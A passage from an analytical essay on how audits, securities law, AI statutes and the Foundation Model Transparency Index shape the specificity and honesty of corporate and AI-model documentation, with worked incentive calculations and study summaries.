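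METR agreed that the risk was very low. The final version of its review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and seventeen in an earlier version, largely because Anthropic had since changed the report. METR still could not confirm some things, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the newer model.

In a second case, in February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, and wrote that none of them believed the model met the threshold, which was roughly the ability to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that five of the 16 had at first answered differently, and that Anthropic had contacted them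 to clarify. One of the five never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15.

The correction hardly changes the result, but METR's other objection is more serious. The survey's lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent, so an employee who put the chance at 40 percent would have counted as not believing the model met the threshold. Anthropic's sentence was specific and almost true, but it could not support the claim that the risk was very low. METR accepted that conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any reports of the model automating a field of research after months of public use.

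Anthropic said it would correct the sentence, and METR wrote one review of the original report and another of the corrected version it expected. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the review of the original. An index should likewise keep the grade of the document as first published and show the corrected grade beside it. If only the final version counts, a company loses nothing by publishing a flattering draft and waiting to see whether anybody objects.

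### What audits do to the choice

Whether audits make companies more honest depends on how the rest of the score works. Suppose a specific claim earns 1 point. Producing it honestly costs the company *c*, measured in points. If the company thinks a point is worth 50 hours of work, for instance, then the 40-hour test of Polish forms costs 0.8. Even a careful company gets 5 percent of such claims wrong by mistake. Auditors check one claim in five, chosen at random, and a false claim loses 5 points. On average,

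honest claim = 1 − *c* − (0.2 × 0.05 × 5) = 0.95 − *c*

fabricated claim = 1 − (0.2 × 5) = 0

A fabricated claim takes no work to write and earns a point, but audits cancel that point on average. The company can also write generic text, which audits can't catch. If a strict grader lets one generic sentence in ten through, generic text earns 0.1 on average, and honesty is the better choice whenever *c* is below 0.85. The 40-hour test is then barely worth running, since it nets 0.15.

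Under presence scoring, generic text earns the full point, while an honest claim earns at most 0.95, even if the test is free. Audits make this slightly worse, because without them an honest claim with a free test would earn as much as generic text. Audits can therefore remove fabricated claims from a presence-scored index and still leave it full of boilerplate.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

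| Rule | Honest claim | Fabricated claim | Generic text | Honesty pays when *c* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above, strict grader | 0.95 − *c* | 0 | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| Presence scoring | 0.95 − *c* | 0 | 1 | Never |
| Auditors miss half of the false claims | 0.975 − *c* | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.475 |
| A false claim loses 20 points | 0.8 − *c* | −3 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| An honest mistake loses only 1 point | 0.99 − *c* | 0 | 0.1 | 0.89 |

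The third row is probably closest to current conditions, because METR had full cooperation and still could not confirm everything. With auditors that weak, the company would rather invent the result than run the 40-hour test.

Raising the penalty would deter honest companies from describing their tests, as well as dishonest ones. With a 20-point penalty, describing the 40-hour test earns nothing on average, and the company does better with a generic sentence. Giving a quarter of a point for admitting that it ran no test has a similar drawback, since it lowers the limit on *c* from 0.85 to 0.70 under the original penalty. That seems acceptable, because readers learn something from an admission but not from the generic sentence.

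The calculation assumes that a company cares only about its average score. Companies also fear embarrassment, and being caught in one fabrication can hurt them far more than losing 5 points. This makes fabrication less attractive, but it also gives lawyers another reason to prefer sentences that nobody can disprove.

### Cost, secrecy and honest mistakes

Checking is slow. METR's first two reviews took ten and seven weeks, each for a single report. Xiao and colleagues collected 366,685 apps and could fully test about one in seventy. An index would have to check every company's easily verified public facts and sample the rest. If a card has 20 checkable claims and five are invented, auditors who choose four at random have a 72 percent chance of picking at least one invented claim. If only one is invented, the chance falls to 20 percent. Auditors should choose the claims after the company has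 published the card. They can choose more of the claims that buyers rely on, as long as part of the sample stays random. Otherwise, companies will neglect the other claims.

Secrecy is harder to deal with, because companies often have good reason to keep private the records that would settle a claim. In the 2025 review, METR compared the full report with the public version and confirmed that Anthropic had marked every removal where it occurred. METR judged the removals justified and persuaded Anthropic to describe part of what was missing. Readers who cannot see the removed text at least learn that someone outside the company has read it and that it contains nothing that would change the argument.

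In exchange, the company gets some control over the reviewer. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review of the research report, but it removed nothing. METR wants to limit such rights to the removal of sensitive details. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), relaying a Reuters investigation, reports that both companies negotiated for restrictions on what independent evaluators could publish, and that OpenAI defended its cuts as protecting confidential information. In December the head of research at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, complained that OpenAI had narrowed a promised four-month assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

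Promises of outside review can be boilerplate too. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to "work towards a practice of" seeking public external review of its risk reports (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*), and it is hard to think of an event that would break this promise. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not done so (Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). More recently, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so a company could meet its pledge by signing a contract.

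An index should therefore give points for an audit only if the company publishes who chose and paid the auditor and whether the company could block or edit the findings. Under this rule, the TRUSTe seal would have earned nothing, and METR's reviews would have earned most of the points, with some deducted for the company's veto.

Honest mistakes need gentler treatment than fabrications, as the last row of the table suggests. Auditors can rarely see intent, but they can look at what the company does next. A company that corrects an error within, say, 30 days could lose only the point it wrongly received. The full penalty would apply to a company that ignores the finding, repeats the error, or has records showing that it knew. This rule would have suited the app developers who followed Flurry's instructions, and it gives companies a reason to tell their suppliers to get things right.

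The direction of the errors is also a clue to whether they are accidental. *Disclosure Divergence* (2026) describes research that found developers declaring both too much and too little data in Google Play's privacy labels. Nobody gains by declaring data that an app does not collect, so some of those developers were confused. If mistakes were equally likely to go either way, ten mistakes would all favour the company about once in a thousand times.

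But mistakes can lean one way without anyone lying, because people tend to recheck results they dislike. Anthropic went back to the five employees whose answers implied a higher risk, but not to the eleven whose answers were reassuring. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, although it had received only summaries of the conversations. When a figure rests on judgement, an auditor should ask the company whether it questioned the good results as closely as the bad ones.

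## What courts, regulators and penalties reward

A court or regulator can make a bad document expensive for a company, while an index can only lower the document's score. Company lawyers edit with judges and officials in mind, and learn more from what they accept than from what they advise. The best evidence comes from the section of American annual reports that lists risks to the business. Congress and the SEC have long told companies to avoid boilerplate there, but companies have kept writing it.

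### Risk warnings in front of judges and SEC staff

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gave companies a *safe harbour*, which usually protects them from liability when investors sue over a failed forecast, if they published "meaningful cautionary statements" with it. Congress's report on the act said boilerplate would not be enough. Since 2005 the SEC has also required a section on risks in annual reports, and its staff send a *comment letter* to a company whose filing seems deficient.

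In *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018), a draft of a study published in 2021, Cazier, McMullin and Treu tested whether judges and SEC staff follow the official advice. They first read 409 rulings, in which judges accepted the company's warnings 264 times and rejected them 145 times. The most common reason for acceptance, given in 94 rulings, was that the company had warned investors that results might differ. Judges praised tailored warnings in 57 rulings, but in 30 they counted length in the company's favor, and in 13 they did the same for similarity to wording that earlier courts had approved. They cited vagueness in only 35 of the rejections.

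They then compared the texts statistically, using 144 lawsuits from 2006 to 2015 and more than 33,000 annual reports, about 1,600 of which had drawn a comment letter about risks. They kept three features apart:

- **Length** is the number of words, compared with the company whose business is most similar.
- **Generic wording** is a low count of named items per word, as in Hope and colleagues' specificity score, again compared with that company.
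- **Standardised wording** is the share of words in sentences that rely on three-word phrases common in the industry.

Generic and standardised wording had a correlation of only 0.22, so they really are separate habits.

| Feature of the risk section | Judges | SEC staff |
|---|---|---|
| Longer | Less often ruled inadequate, though the link weakens after allowing for the topics covered | No link |
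| More generic | Less often ruled inadequate | Weak link, which disappears when all three features are considered together |
| More standardised | No clear link | Less often questioned |

The probability that a judge would rule the warnings inadequate fell by 13.7 percent as generic wording rose from the 25th to the 75th percentile, and by 7.6 percent over the same range for length. After such a ruling, the court is much less likely to dismiss the case early. The effect on comment letters was far smaller, a fall of about 0.5 percent over the same range of standardised wording, and it appeared only for phrases common within an industry, not for those common to the whole stock market.

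The court result came mostly from missing names of people, places and organisations. Hope and colleagues found that investors reacted to amounts and dates but hardly at all to names. So a company might be able to give investors the amounts and dates they use without weakening its position in court.

### Why vague warnings do well

A specific warning covers fewer outcomes than a general one. If the form-reading company warns that its model misreads dates on Polish forms, that warning doesn't cover a customer's lawsuit over misread names on Czech forms. "The model may make mistakes" would cover both. In 56 of the rulings that Cazier and colleagues read, the judge accepted the warnings partly because they included the risk that came true, which gives lawyers a reason to list every possible risk.

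In a sample of 200 comment letters, SEC staff also asked companies to add a risk more often (57 times) than to remove one (7 times). Their most frequent request, made 84 times, was for more specific information, so they do object to generic text when they examine it. But each office reviews companies in the same industry, and a section that resembles other companies' sections may never get a close look. Judges also have a reason to favour familiar wording, because the law expects them to follow precedent.

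Companies can also learn which risk sections are likely to avoid SEC comments. A director at one of the four largest accounting firms told Cazier and colleagues that his firm keeps a database of risk sections and SEC comments, which it can use to model how likely a client is to receive a comment letter. In effect, the firm can grade a draft against the SEC's past behaviour, which contradicts the SEC's published guidance.

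These findings are all correlations. Companies with long, generic warnings may have better lawyers, who would also argue their cases better. The lawsuit sample is small for an analysis with so many control variables, and it includes only companies that were sued. If specific warnings stop investors from suing, the sample would miss their main benefit. The SEC also doesn't publish a list of the reports it reviews, although the result for standardised wording held among companies that had received a letter on any subject.

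### What boilerplate costs in a share offering

Investors can punish boilerplate even when judges do not. In *Boilerplate and the Impact of Disclosure in Securities Dealmaking*, McClane (2019) studied 2,751 companies that went public between 1996 and 2015 and measured how much of each prospectus repeated language from other companies' recent offerings. On average, 10 percent more boilerplate was associated with $65,000 less in legal fees, but also with as much as $5 million to $6 million in lost proceeds, because the company sold its shares for less than the market was willing to pay.

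A company might still accept the trade without noticing it, because somebody has to approve the legal bill but no bill shows the money lost by selling shares too cheaply. McClane thinks the best explanation is that boilerplate replaces the work of finding things out, which lets a company hide sensitive facts or cut short its own checks if it is willing to pay for this. He found no sign that boilerplate made offerings faster or reduced scrutiny from the SEC. The figures are again correlations, and a company that is hard to value for other reasons might both copy more text and sell at a lower price.

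His example is Wayfair, an online furniture shop. Half of the risk warnings in its prospectus contained copied language, compared with an average of 32 percent. It described its competitors as "furniture stores, big box retailers, department stores" and similar groups, and did not name Overstock.com, a close rival. When analysts pointed this out months later, the shares fell by more than 11 percent and investors sued. The court accepted the generic list and dismissed the case.

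In McClane's data, 10 percent more boilerplate in some sections of the prospectus was also associated with a 1.5 to 4 percent higher probability of a fraud lawsuit. This seems to contradict the court rulings, but boilerplate could both attract lawsuits and help companies win them. The legal setting also differs, because the 1995 safe harbour does not cover initial public offerings.

### Volunteers and conscripts

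Until 2005, companies wrote risk sections mainly for the protection of the safe harbour. That year the SEC made the sections mandatory, which allows a comparison between companies that wrote about risk because they feared lawsuits and those that wrote because they had to. Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick?*, followed 181 companies with a high risk of being sued and 112 with a low risk from 1996 to 2010.

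The high-risk companies wrote much more. Their median risk section grew from 265 words in 1996 to 6,602 in 2010, while the median for the low-risk companies never exceeded 600 words before the requirement. To measure copying from the previous year, the researchers used

resemblance = three-word phrases in both versions ÷ three-word phrases in either version

where 1 means that the two versions are identical. The median was 0.61 for high-risk companies and 0.77 for low-risk ones, so the companies that feared lawsuits revised their text more. Two different companies' sections typically scored 0.01. The high-risk companies' text was also slightly easier to read by the Fog index, for what that is worth.

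Once the SEC required a risk section, the low-risk companies wrote far longer ones and revised them heavily in the first year. Their resemblance score then returned to its old level. The differences between the two groups in copying and readability largely disappeared. More importantly, so did the difference in how section length related to later swings in share price. In the voluntary years, longer sections from high-risk companies were followed by larger swings the next year, which suggests that investors learned something from the text. This was not true for low-risk companies. After 2005, there was no clear difference between the groups in this relationship.

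So the fear of lawsuits improved these documents in some ways, which is evidence against blaming liability for all their faults. But Nelson and Pritchard did not measure how specific the text was, and a company can revise a vague warning every year. They also found that companies added text when their risk of being sued rose but did not remove any when it fell, a pattern that will eventually make the documents very long.

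### The SEC's attempts at reform

In 2020 the SEC amended its rules to make risk sections shorter. Companies had to add a summary if the section exceeded 15 pages, and had to put any generic risks at the end under the heading "General Risk Factors". Kingsley, Solomon and Jaconi's *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier* tracked 434 of the largest American companies. Their average section grew from 12.2 pages before the change to 13.3 a year after it and 13.7 in the fourth year. Nearly a third of the companies used the "General Risk Factors" heading, although the SEC had meant to discourage generic risks. Deloitte and the USC Risk Management Program (2021) found that most companies that had to write a summary copied their existing subheadings word for word.

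Covid-19 and climate change gave companies new risks to describe in these years, so the sections might have grown even more under the old rules. Still, the amendments changed the headings without removing the legal reasons for long lists.

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, agreed with this diagnosis in a February 2026 speech, published as *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*. He voted for the 2005 requirement as a commissioner, expecting two or three pages on "what keeps management up at night". He now calls the result "disclosure written by lawyers for lawyers" and offers two remedies, depending on what the section is for.

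If the risk section of an annual report is meant to inform investors, the SEC or the company could keep a separate list of risks that affect nearly every company, such as natural disasters and new legislation. The report would refer to the list and add only the risks particular to the company. If the section is really a legal defence, the SEC could create a new safe harbour, under which leaving out the effects of publicised events likely to hit most companies would not count as a material omission.

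Both ideas have critics. Krysa (2026) notes in *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* that courts would have to decide which risks are likely to affect "most companies", and could disagree. According to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate*, the US Chamber of Commerce supports a safe harbour. Norges Bank Investment Management, which invests Norway's oil fund, replied that when a risk is common, investors most need to know how exposed each company is and what it plans to do.

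The SEC does not appear to have proposed either idea as a rule. In May 2026 it proposed a more drastic change, under which about 80 percent of public companies could leave risk factors out of their annual and quarterly reports (Foley & Lardner, *SEC Proposes Reforms to Filer Status Categories and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations*, 2026). Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, urged the SEC not to adopt the plan in its current form, partly because it would exempt most public companies from rules that Congress wrote for public companies. Omitting the section would remove the boilerplate, but also whatever investors had learned from the rest of it.

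### Moving common text out of AI documents

A shared list would suit AI documentation better than annual reports, because many models fail in the same few ways. A standards body could publish numbered entries such as "language models sometimes state false things confidently" and "accuracy varies between languages". A card would cite the list, and a grader would give no credit for repeating an entry. To earn credit, the form-reading company would have to report that its own model misreads 14 percent of dates. The body could also keep legal definitions in the list, so that each framework doesn't have to reprint them.

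Norges Bank's objection applies here. It is common knowledge that accuracy varies between languages, but the tax office needs to know how much it varies in this product. Each entry should therefore come with a question about exposure, such as "Which languages did you test, and what were the error rates?" Otherwise developers could cite entry 12 without giving those details, and the list would make boilerplate faster to write.

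Warnings that ordinary users must act on should also stay in the card itself. A clerk who opens a card to learn how to use the software is unlikely to follow a link to a standards body's website, and a doctor should not have to. Background that developers and regulators already know can go behind a link.

Lawyers will keep copying the common warnings into every document unless the list also makes it legally safe to leave them out. A law could say that a company is not at fault for omitting a listed risk unless its own exposure is unusual. The list would spare courts some of the argument that worries Krysa, since anyone can look up whether a risk is on it. But companies would then lobby to add their most embarrassing defects. If "models may mislead their users" were on the list, a developer whose tests had shown its model to be unusually deceptive could claim that everyone had been warned.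 The exception for unusual exposure would have to be strict, and a company's own test results should decide whether it applies.

### Fines for broken promises

AI laws set financial penalties for some of the same choices. California's SB 53 allows the attorney general to seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report a serious incident, making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and failing to follow the company's own safety framework. New York's act will allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

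The fine for breaking one's own framework is unusual because the company writes the rule that it can later be punished for breaking. Suppose a developer that releases one major model a year is considering a promise of four weeks of outside testing before each release. It expects to miss the deadline one year in ten, and thinks that the attorney general would then win the full fine half of the time. The promise costs, on average,

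0.1 × 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $50,000 a year

while "We carry out outside testing as appropriate" costs nothing, because no event could break it. The lawyers will recommend the second sentence. This is the audit problem again, in which a penalty for false claims left generic text untouched, except that here the company is fined for a promise it meant to keep.

The size of the effect is uncertain. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For them, $50,000 is trivial, and even the full fine is less than a fifth of a percent of revenue. Bad publicity and private lawsuits probably worry them more. Companies also weaken their promises without any fine, as xAI did before California's governor signed the law. A month after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but the timing alone does not show that the law was the reason.

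California's law also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies therefore risk less by making specific promises, since they can withdraw a promise before breaking it, but this also makes the promises less valuable to readers. Critics can still challenge the published justification.

The EU's fines are much larger. For providers of general-purpose models, the AI Act caps fines at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could owe €3 billion. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the act, refusing access to a model, or giving "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" in reply to a request. A vague reply to the AI Office can therefore lead to a fine, whereas a company that discloses too little in an American annual report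 may get a letter asking for more.

The act has no separate fine for a provider that breaks its own framework, although the Commission considers commitments under a code of practice when it sets the amount of a fine. The Commission can also ask follow-up questions in private, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's report. A provider therefore has less to gain from vagueness in its EU file than in a public framework, which competitors and investors' lawyers also read. The AI Office has only just begun to send requests, so it is too early to know what it will accept. If its staff compare providers' files, as SEC staff seem to do, the files will soon resemble each other.

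### The case for liability

The law should keep punishing false statements and broken promises. Without a penalty, a specific promise would carry no more risk than a vague one, but readers would have no reason to believe it. Fear of lawsuits made the high-risk companies that Nelson and Pritchard studied write more and revise more before anyone ordered them to.

Liability also penalizes false claims that a careful reader could not detect. Kingsley and colleagues describe two examples from 2024. In March the SEC settled with two investment advisers over false statements about their use of AI, and in June it charged the founder of an AI recruitment company with fraud over claims about customers and revenue. These companies' documents would have seemed specific to a buyer.

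The SEC accused the software company SolarWinds of misleading investors about its security, citing internal documents that allegedly contradicted its public statements. In July 2024 a court dismissed most of the charges, including those about the company's risk section, which warned that attacks might happen. The surviving fraud charges concerned a statement on its website that described its password and access controls. If that description was false, the court was right to let those charges continue, but a lawyer reading the decision would also learn to describe fewer safeguards.

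### Reducing the conflict

Lawmakers can make the vague sentence a worse choice without changing the penalties. The most direct way is to require *minimum content*, a list of facts that a document must contain. If the law required a framework to state how long outside testers get before a release, "as appropriate" would be a violation. Suppose the attorney general won the full fine for that omission in one year out of five. The vague sentence would then cost $200,000 a year on average, four times as much as the promise of four weeks. The company could still promise only one day, but readers could compare that with a rival's promise. New York's requirement to describe ten matters "in detail" partly does this, if the state enforces those two words.

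In 20 of the rulings that Cazier and colleagues read, judges rejected a warning because it described something already happening as only a possibility. An AI regulator could apply the same rule to cards, though it would need access to companies' test logs. If the form-reading company's log shows that the model misread 14 percent of dates in March, then "The model may make mistakes" would count as misleading from April onwards.

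Protecting companies that make honest errors would make it less expensive for them to be specific. SB 53 exempts false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This covers a wrongly copied error rate, but it does not clearly cover a broken promise. A developer that promised testers four weeks but gave them only three because a laboratory flooded could still be fined. A better rule would cut the fine by 90% if the company reports the breach itself within a month, which would reduce the cost of the four-week promise from $50,000 a year to $5,000.

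Such protection has to depend on something an official can check, such as a date. The safe harbour of 1995 depends on whether a warning is "meaningful", and after twenty years of rulings some judges were counting pages to decide.

*Confidential annexes* address companies' fear of helping competitors and attackers. The company publishes a short version and gives the authorities the full one. SB 53 already lets developers remove passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, provided they describe the kind of material removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Companies may move everything informative into the annex. To prevent this, the public version should be required to state the result and the decision that followed from it, leaving only the method for the annex. Customers of the form-reading company would read that 14 percent of dates were wrong and that the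 company now recommends a manual check. The taxpayers' forms would stay with the regulator.

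## Changing the criteria once developers know them

Companies read a published rubric closely, and after a few years they may all meet a criterion that once separated informative documents from empty ones. The index-maker can then rewrite the rubric, but the new scores will not be comparable with the old ones. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades the developers of general-purpose models, has faced this problem over three editions.

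### Three editions of one index

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (October 2023), by researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton, scored ten companies on 100 criteria, giving zero or one point for each. About a third of the criteria concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another third concern the model and its risks, and the rest concern what happens after release. The team searched the web for what the companies had published. The average score was 37 and the highest was 54. Rishi Bommasani, one of the researchers, hoped the comparison with competitors would motivate companies to improve, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

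The second edition, in May 2024, kept the same criteria but changed how the team gathered evidence. Companies now wrote reports addressing each criterion, and the researchers scored them. The average score rose to 58. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that the average company disclosed previously non-public information on 16.6 criteria, which added 14.2 points to its score. All eight developers in both editions improved, by between 1 point (OpenAI) and 50 points (AI21 Labs).

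The team replaced most of the rubric for the third edition in December 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists 55 new criteria, 9 unchanged ones, and 36 made by modifying, splitting or merging old ones. The average score was 41. No newer edition appears to have come out by early December 2026, and *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) still used this one in October.

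One reason for the rewrite was that companies had been earning points for useless statements. The old rubric accepted "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities", so a company could list "text generation", which every language model can do. To earn the point now, a company has to list the abilities it specifically trained for in post-training, the stage after the model has learned from its main body of text. Only seven of the 13 companies did. The others mostly listed things their models do well, without saying whether they had trained for them.

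The team also made some criteria easier. A company now only has to name its five largest data sources of each kind, because hardly anyone had listed them all. If a company doesn't know how much energy its training used, it can earn the point by saying so and naming the cloud provider that knows. The new rubric may well be harder overall, but nobody appears to have scored the same documents under both versions to measure the difference.

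### What changed between 58 and 41

The Stanford institute that houses the project announced the result under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). But the criteria, the companies scored and who wrote the reports had all changed at once. Averaging individual companies' scores in different groups removes the effects of the changes in companies and report writers, but not the effect of the new criteria.

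| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies graded that year (14, then 13) | 58 | 41 | −17 |
| The nine graded in both years | 55 | 49 | −6 |
| The seven that wrote their own report in both years | 56 | 54 | −2 |

Most of the fall comes from the choice of companies. The five developers that left the Index had averaged 63 in 2024, while the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22 in 2025. Of the nine that stayed, Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, so the Index team compiled theirs from public sources.

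The last row offers only limited reassurance, since the average would have fallen by 7 points without IBM. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16, while the other five companies lost points. Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14. Because the criteria differ, these figures don't distinguish companies that disclosed less from companies that faced harder questions.

The seven reports that companies wrote averaged 54, and the six that the team wrote averaged 25. A company can include unpublished facts in its report, while the team can use only what it finds. But companies that refuse to write a report may also be more secretive. Wan and colleagues tested this with six criteria that anyone can check, such as whether the company has released the model's weights. The companies that wrote reports met 4.6 of the six on average, and the others met 3.5. So the companies that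 refused seem to be less open, but this gap is much smaller than the one in total scores.

### What companies stopped publishing

Better evidence of a real decline comes from companies that answered a question in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs reported 1.2 trillion tokens of training data in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft as its computing provider the first year but named no provider the next. Meta first stated that it used 16,000 chips of a particular type, then a year later gave the type and the total hours of use but not the number of chips.

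In 2024 AI21 Labs had also disclosed the energy and emissions from training its model. In 2025 it replaced the figures with a generic sentence saying that its computing providers have "active sustainability and carbon offset programs", and the graders gave it no point. Other losses of detail do not affect the score, because a criterion is worth either one point or none. For example, the company had listed 768 chips of one type and 2,048 of another, and later wrote that it had used about 1,500 processors, split roughly 60 to 40.

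Wan and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so they do not show how common such losses are. Some are not failures of documentation. Mistral, for example, lost the point for open weights because it does not let people download its 2025 flagship model.

Islam and Zaman examined open models more systematically, applying 24 of the 2025 criteria, all about pretraining, to 41 releases or groups of releases. In 24 comparisons between consecutive releases in the same family, the score fell 11 times, rose 6 times and stayed the same 7 times. Later releases lost credit on a criterion 38 times and gained it 28 times. The rubric stayed the same throughout, so changes to the criteria cannot explain the losses.

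Total scores hid some of the losses. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, two versions of an open model, both scored 17 out of 24, but OLMo 3 met three criteria that OLMo 2 had missed and missed three that OLMo 2 had met. Llama 3.1 scored higher than Llama 2 even though Meta no longer gave enough detail on two points about data.

The method probably exaggerates the decline a little. A later release lost the point if its documents did not say that an earlier description still applied, even if the training had not changed. Islam and Zaman also scored what was available in 2026, so developers had had more time to document older models. A developer could avoid the first problem by adding a specific sentence such as "We processed the data as described in the 2024 report", which takes almost no effort.

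### New facts and better answers

In 2025 the team sent draft scores to all 13 companies and gave them a week to reply. Emails and meetings with the researchers often followed. On average, companies clarified, corrected or otherwise updated their answers on 18.9 criteria and raised their scores by 9.7 points, or about one point for every two updates. AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points.

Wan and colleagues count all updates together, so the 9.7 points could come mostly from new facts or mostly from clearer answers. In the 2024 edition, Bommasani and colleagues describe what companies had added, which gives some idea of the mixture. Readers learn more from some of these additions than from others.

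| What the company added | Example from 2024 | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| A new fact | Writer trained its models on 1,024 chips for 74 days, using 812 MWh of energy | Something nobody outside could have known |
| A statement that the question does not apply | Three developers use no data workers outside their own organisation | Something real, but nothing about anyone's pay |
| A clearer account of public rules | Amazon explained how its two policies on use of its models work together | Little that is new, though it is easier to find |

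Statements that a developer uses no outside workers had a large effect on the average score for data labour, which covers the people who write or label training material. The average share of points earned rose from 17 to 50 percent, but it was only 36 percent among the 11 developers that made no such statement. These statements deserve credit if true, but a drop in the number of developers using outside workers does not mean that information about working conditions has improved.

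Poor searching in 2023 may explain some of the 2024 rise that did not come from new information. The researchers tested this indirectly in 2025 by building a search agent on Anthropic's Claude 4 and running it on the six companies that had not written reports. For each criterion, the agent could search the company's own sites up to ten times and read the documents it found. It found information that human searchers had missed on 13 criteria per company, but missed information they had found on 8. Human searchers probably overlooked some information in 2023 too.

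The agent was best at finding facts scattered over many web pages, such as rules for users. It was worse at questions about data and computing, which require close reading of a few technical documents. It also returned material that only looked relevant, and it often took an expert to recognize this. This is a good reason for index-makers to use both the agent and people, since the people mostly missed information and rarely made it up.

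Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed on 89.4 percent of the 1,300 scores, up from about 85 percent in the earlier editions. The more precise criteria probably helped, but so did the lower scores, because two graders agree by chance more often when most answers fail. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement. With draft scores averaging about 31, it would be roughly 0.75, which is good for questions of this kind.

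Fewer companies now take part. In 2024 the team contacted 19 companies and 14 submitted reports, while in 2025 it contacted 23 and only 7 did. One company that declined said it was not an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency did not suit a business selling to other businesses, and a third that its staff were too busy. The second reason is hard to accept, because the three top-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. None of the three that declined cited the stricter rubric, but companies seldom say they expect a bad grade.

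### Signs that companies are writing for the score

Four patterns should make an index-maker suspicious, though each can also have an innocent explanation.

The most obvious sign that developers are writing to the criteria is that scores rise mainly on the easiest ones. In 2024, 12 of the 14 developers described their model's risks, but only 5 had tested it for unintentional harm and 4 for deliberate misuse. Scores for rules about how a model should behave rose from 23 to 69 percent, and such rules are fairly easy to write down. But scores for computing power also rose, from 17 to 51 percent, even though companies had to publish awkward figures about energy and hardware, so the 2024 gains were not limited to easy criteria. An index-maker can check where gains are concentrated by estimating, before grading starts, how much work each criterion takes, and then comparing the gains on the easy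 and hard ones.

A *saturated* criterion, one that nearly every company meets, no longer distinguishes between them. In 2025 every company earned the four points for a log of changes, terms of use, a list of permitted users and a list of permitted uses. Those four points make up more than a quarter of the 14 that xAI and Midjourney each scored. A criterion may be saturated because companies have learned an easy phrase that earns the point, because the index has led them to disclose more, or because their lawyers would require the document anyway. Reading ten of the answers should show which explanation is right.

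Documents may also grow more alike. Companies' answers in 2025 were more uniform than before, which Wan and colleagues attribute to the sample answers that the team supplied for the first time. Almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the samples, but they also include facts specific to the company. IBM estimated that its model had cost $10 million, including $4 million for preparing data, and it was the only company to name its licensed data sources.

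Refusals are less useful when they all give the same reason. Anthropic responded to 27 of the 100 criteria with the same sentence about protecting competitive advantages and intellectual property, which any company could have used. Google declined to answer 30, but sometimes gave a reason specific to the question. For example, it argued that figures on computing power and details of a model's design could together help competitors reconstruct its methods. Neither company earned points for refusing, but critics can at least dispute Google's specific reasons.

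The strongest sign that criteria need changing is a widening gap between scores and spot checks. Suppose an index averages 50 one year, and auditors confirm 90 of 100 randomly chosen claims. The next year the average is 65, but auditors confirm only 65 of 100. Multiplying the score by the confirmed share gives 45 points in the first year and about 42 in the second, so the average rose 15 points while the amount of reliable information fell slightly. The model that Scale AI trained with a weak grader showed the same pattern. The Transparency Index has no such data because its team scores what companies disclose without auditing it.

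### Stricter wording, rotation, secrecy and retirement

Stricter wording deals most directly with answers like "text generation". It is fair because every company faces the same question, and predictable if the index-maker announces it well before companies start writing. Bommasani and colleagues said in 2024 that they might split ambiguous criteria and raise thresholds. The index-maker can also test a new wording before publishing it, using the planted generic cards used to calibrate graders. But companies may decline to take part if the questions become too much work, leaving the index-maker only the public record to grade. Frequent small changes are also a nuisance for companies that need several departments to approve each answer.

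Rotation means using a different set of published criteria each year. Companies then have less time to perfect a stock answer to any one question, and each year's report can be shorter. But a company that releases its main model in a year without questions on energy has less reason to measure energy, and readers can't follow that topic over time. Keeping perhaps 60 criteria and changing the other 40 is better. The 2025 revision kept only nine, far too few to show a trend, because one extra point would move a company's score on them by 11 percentage points.

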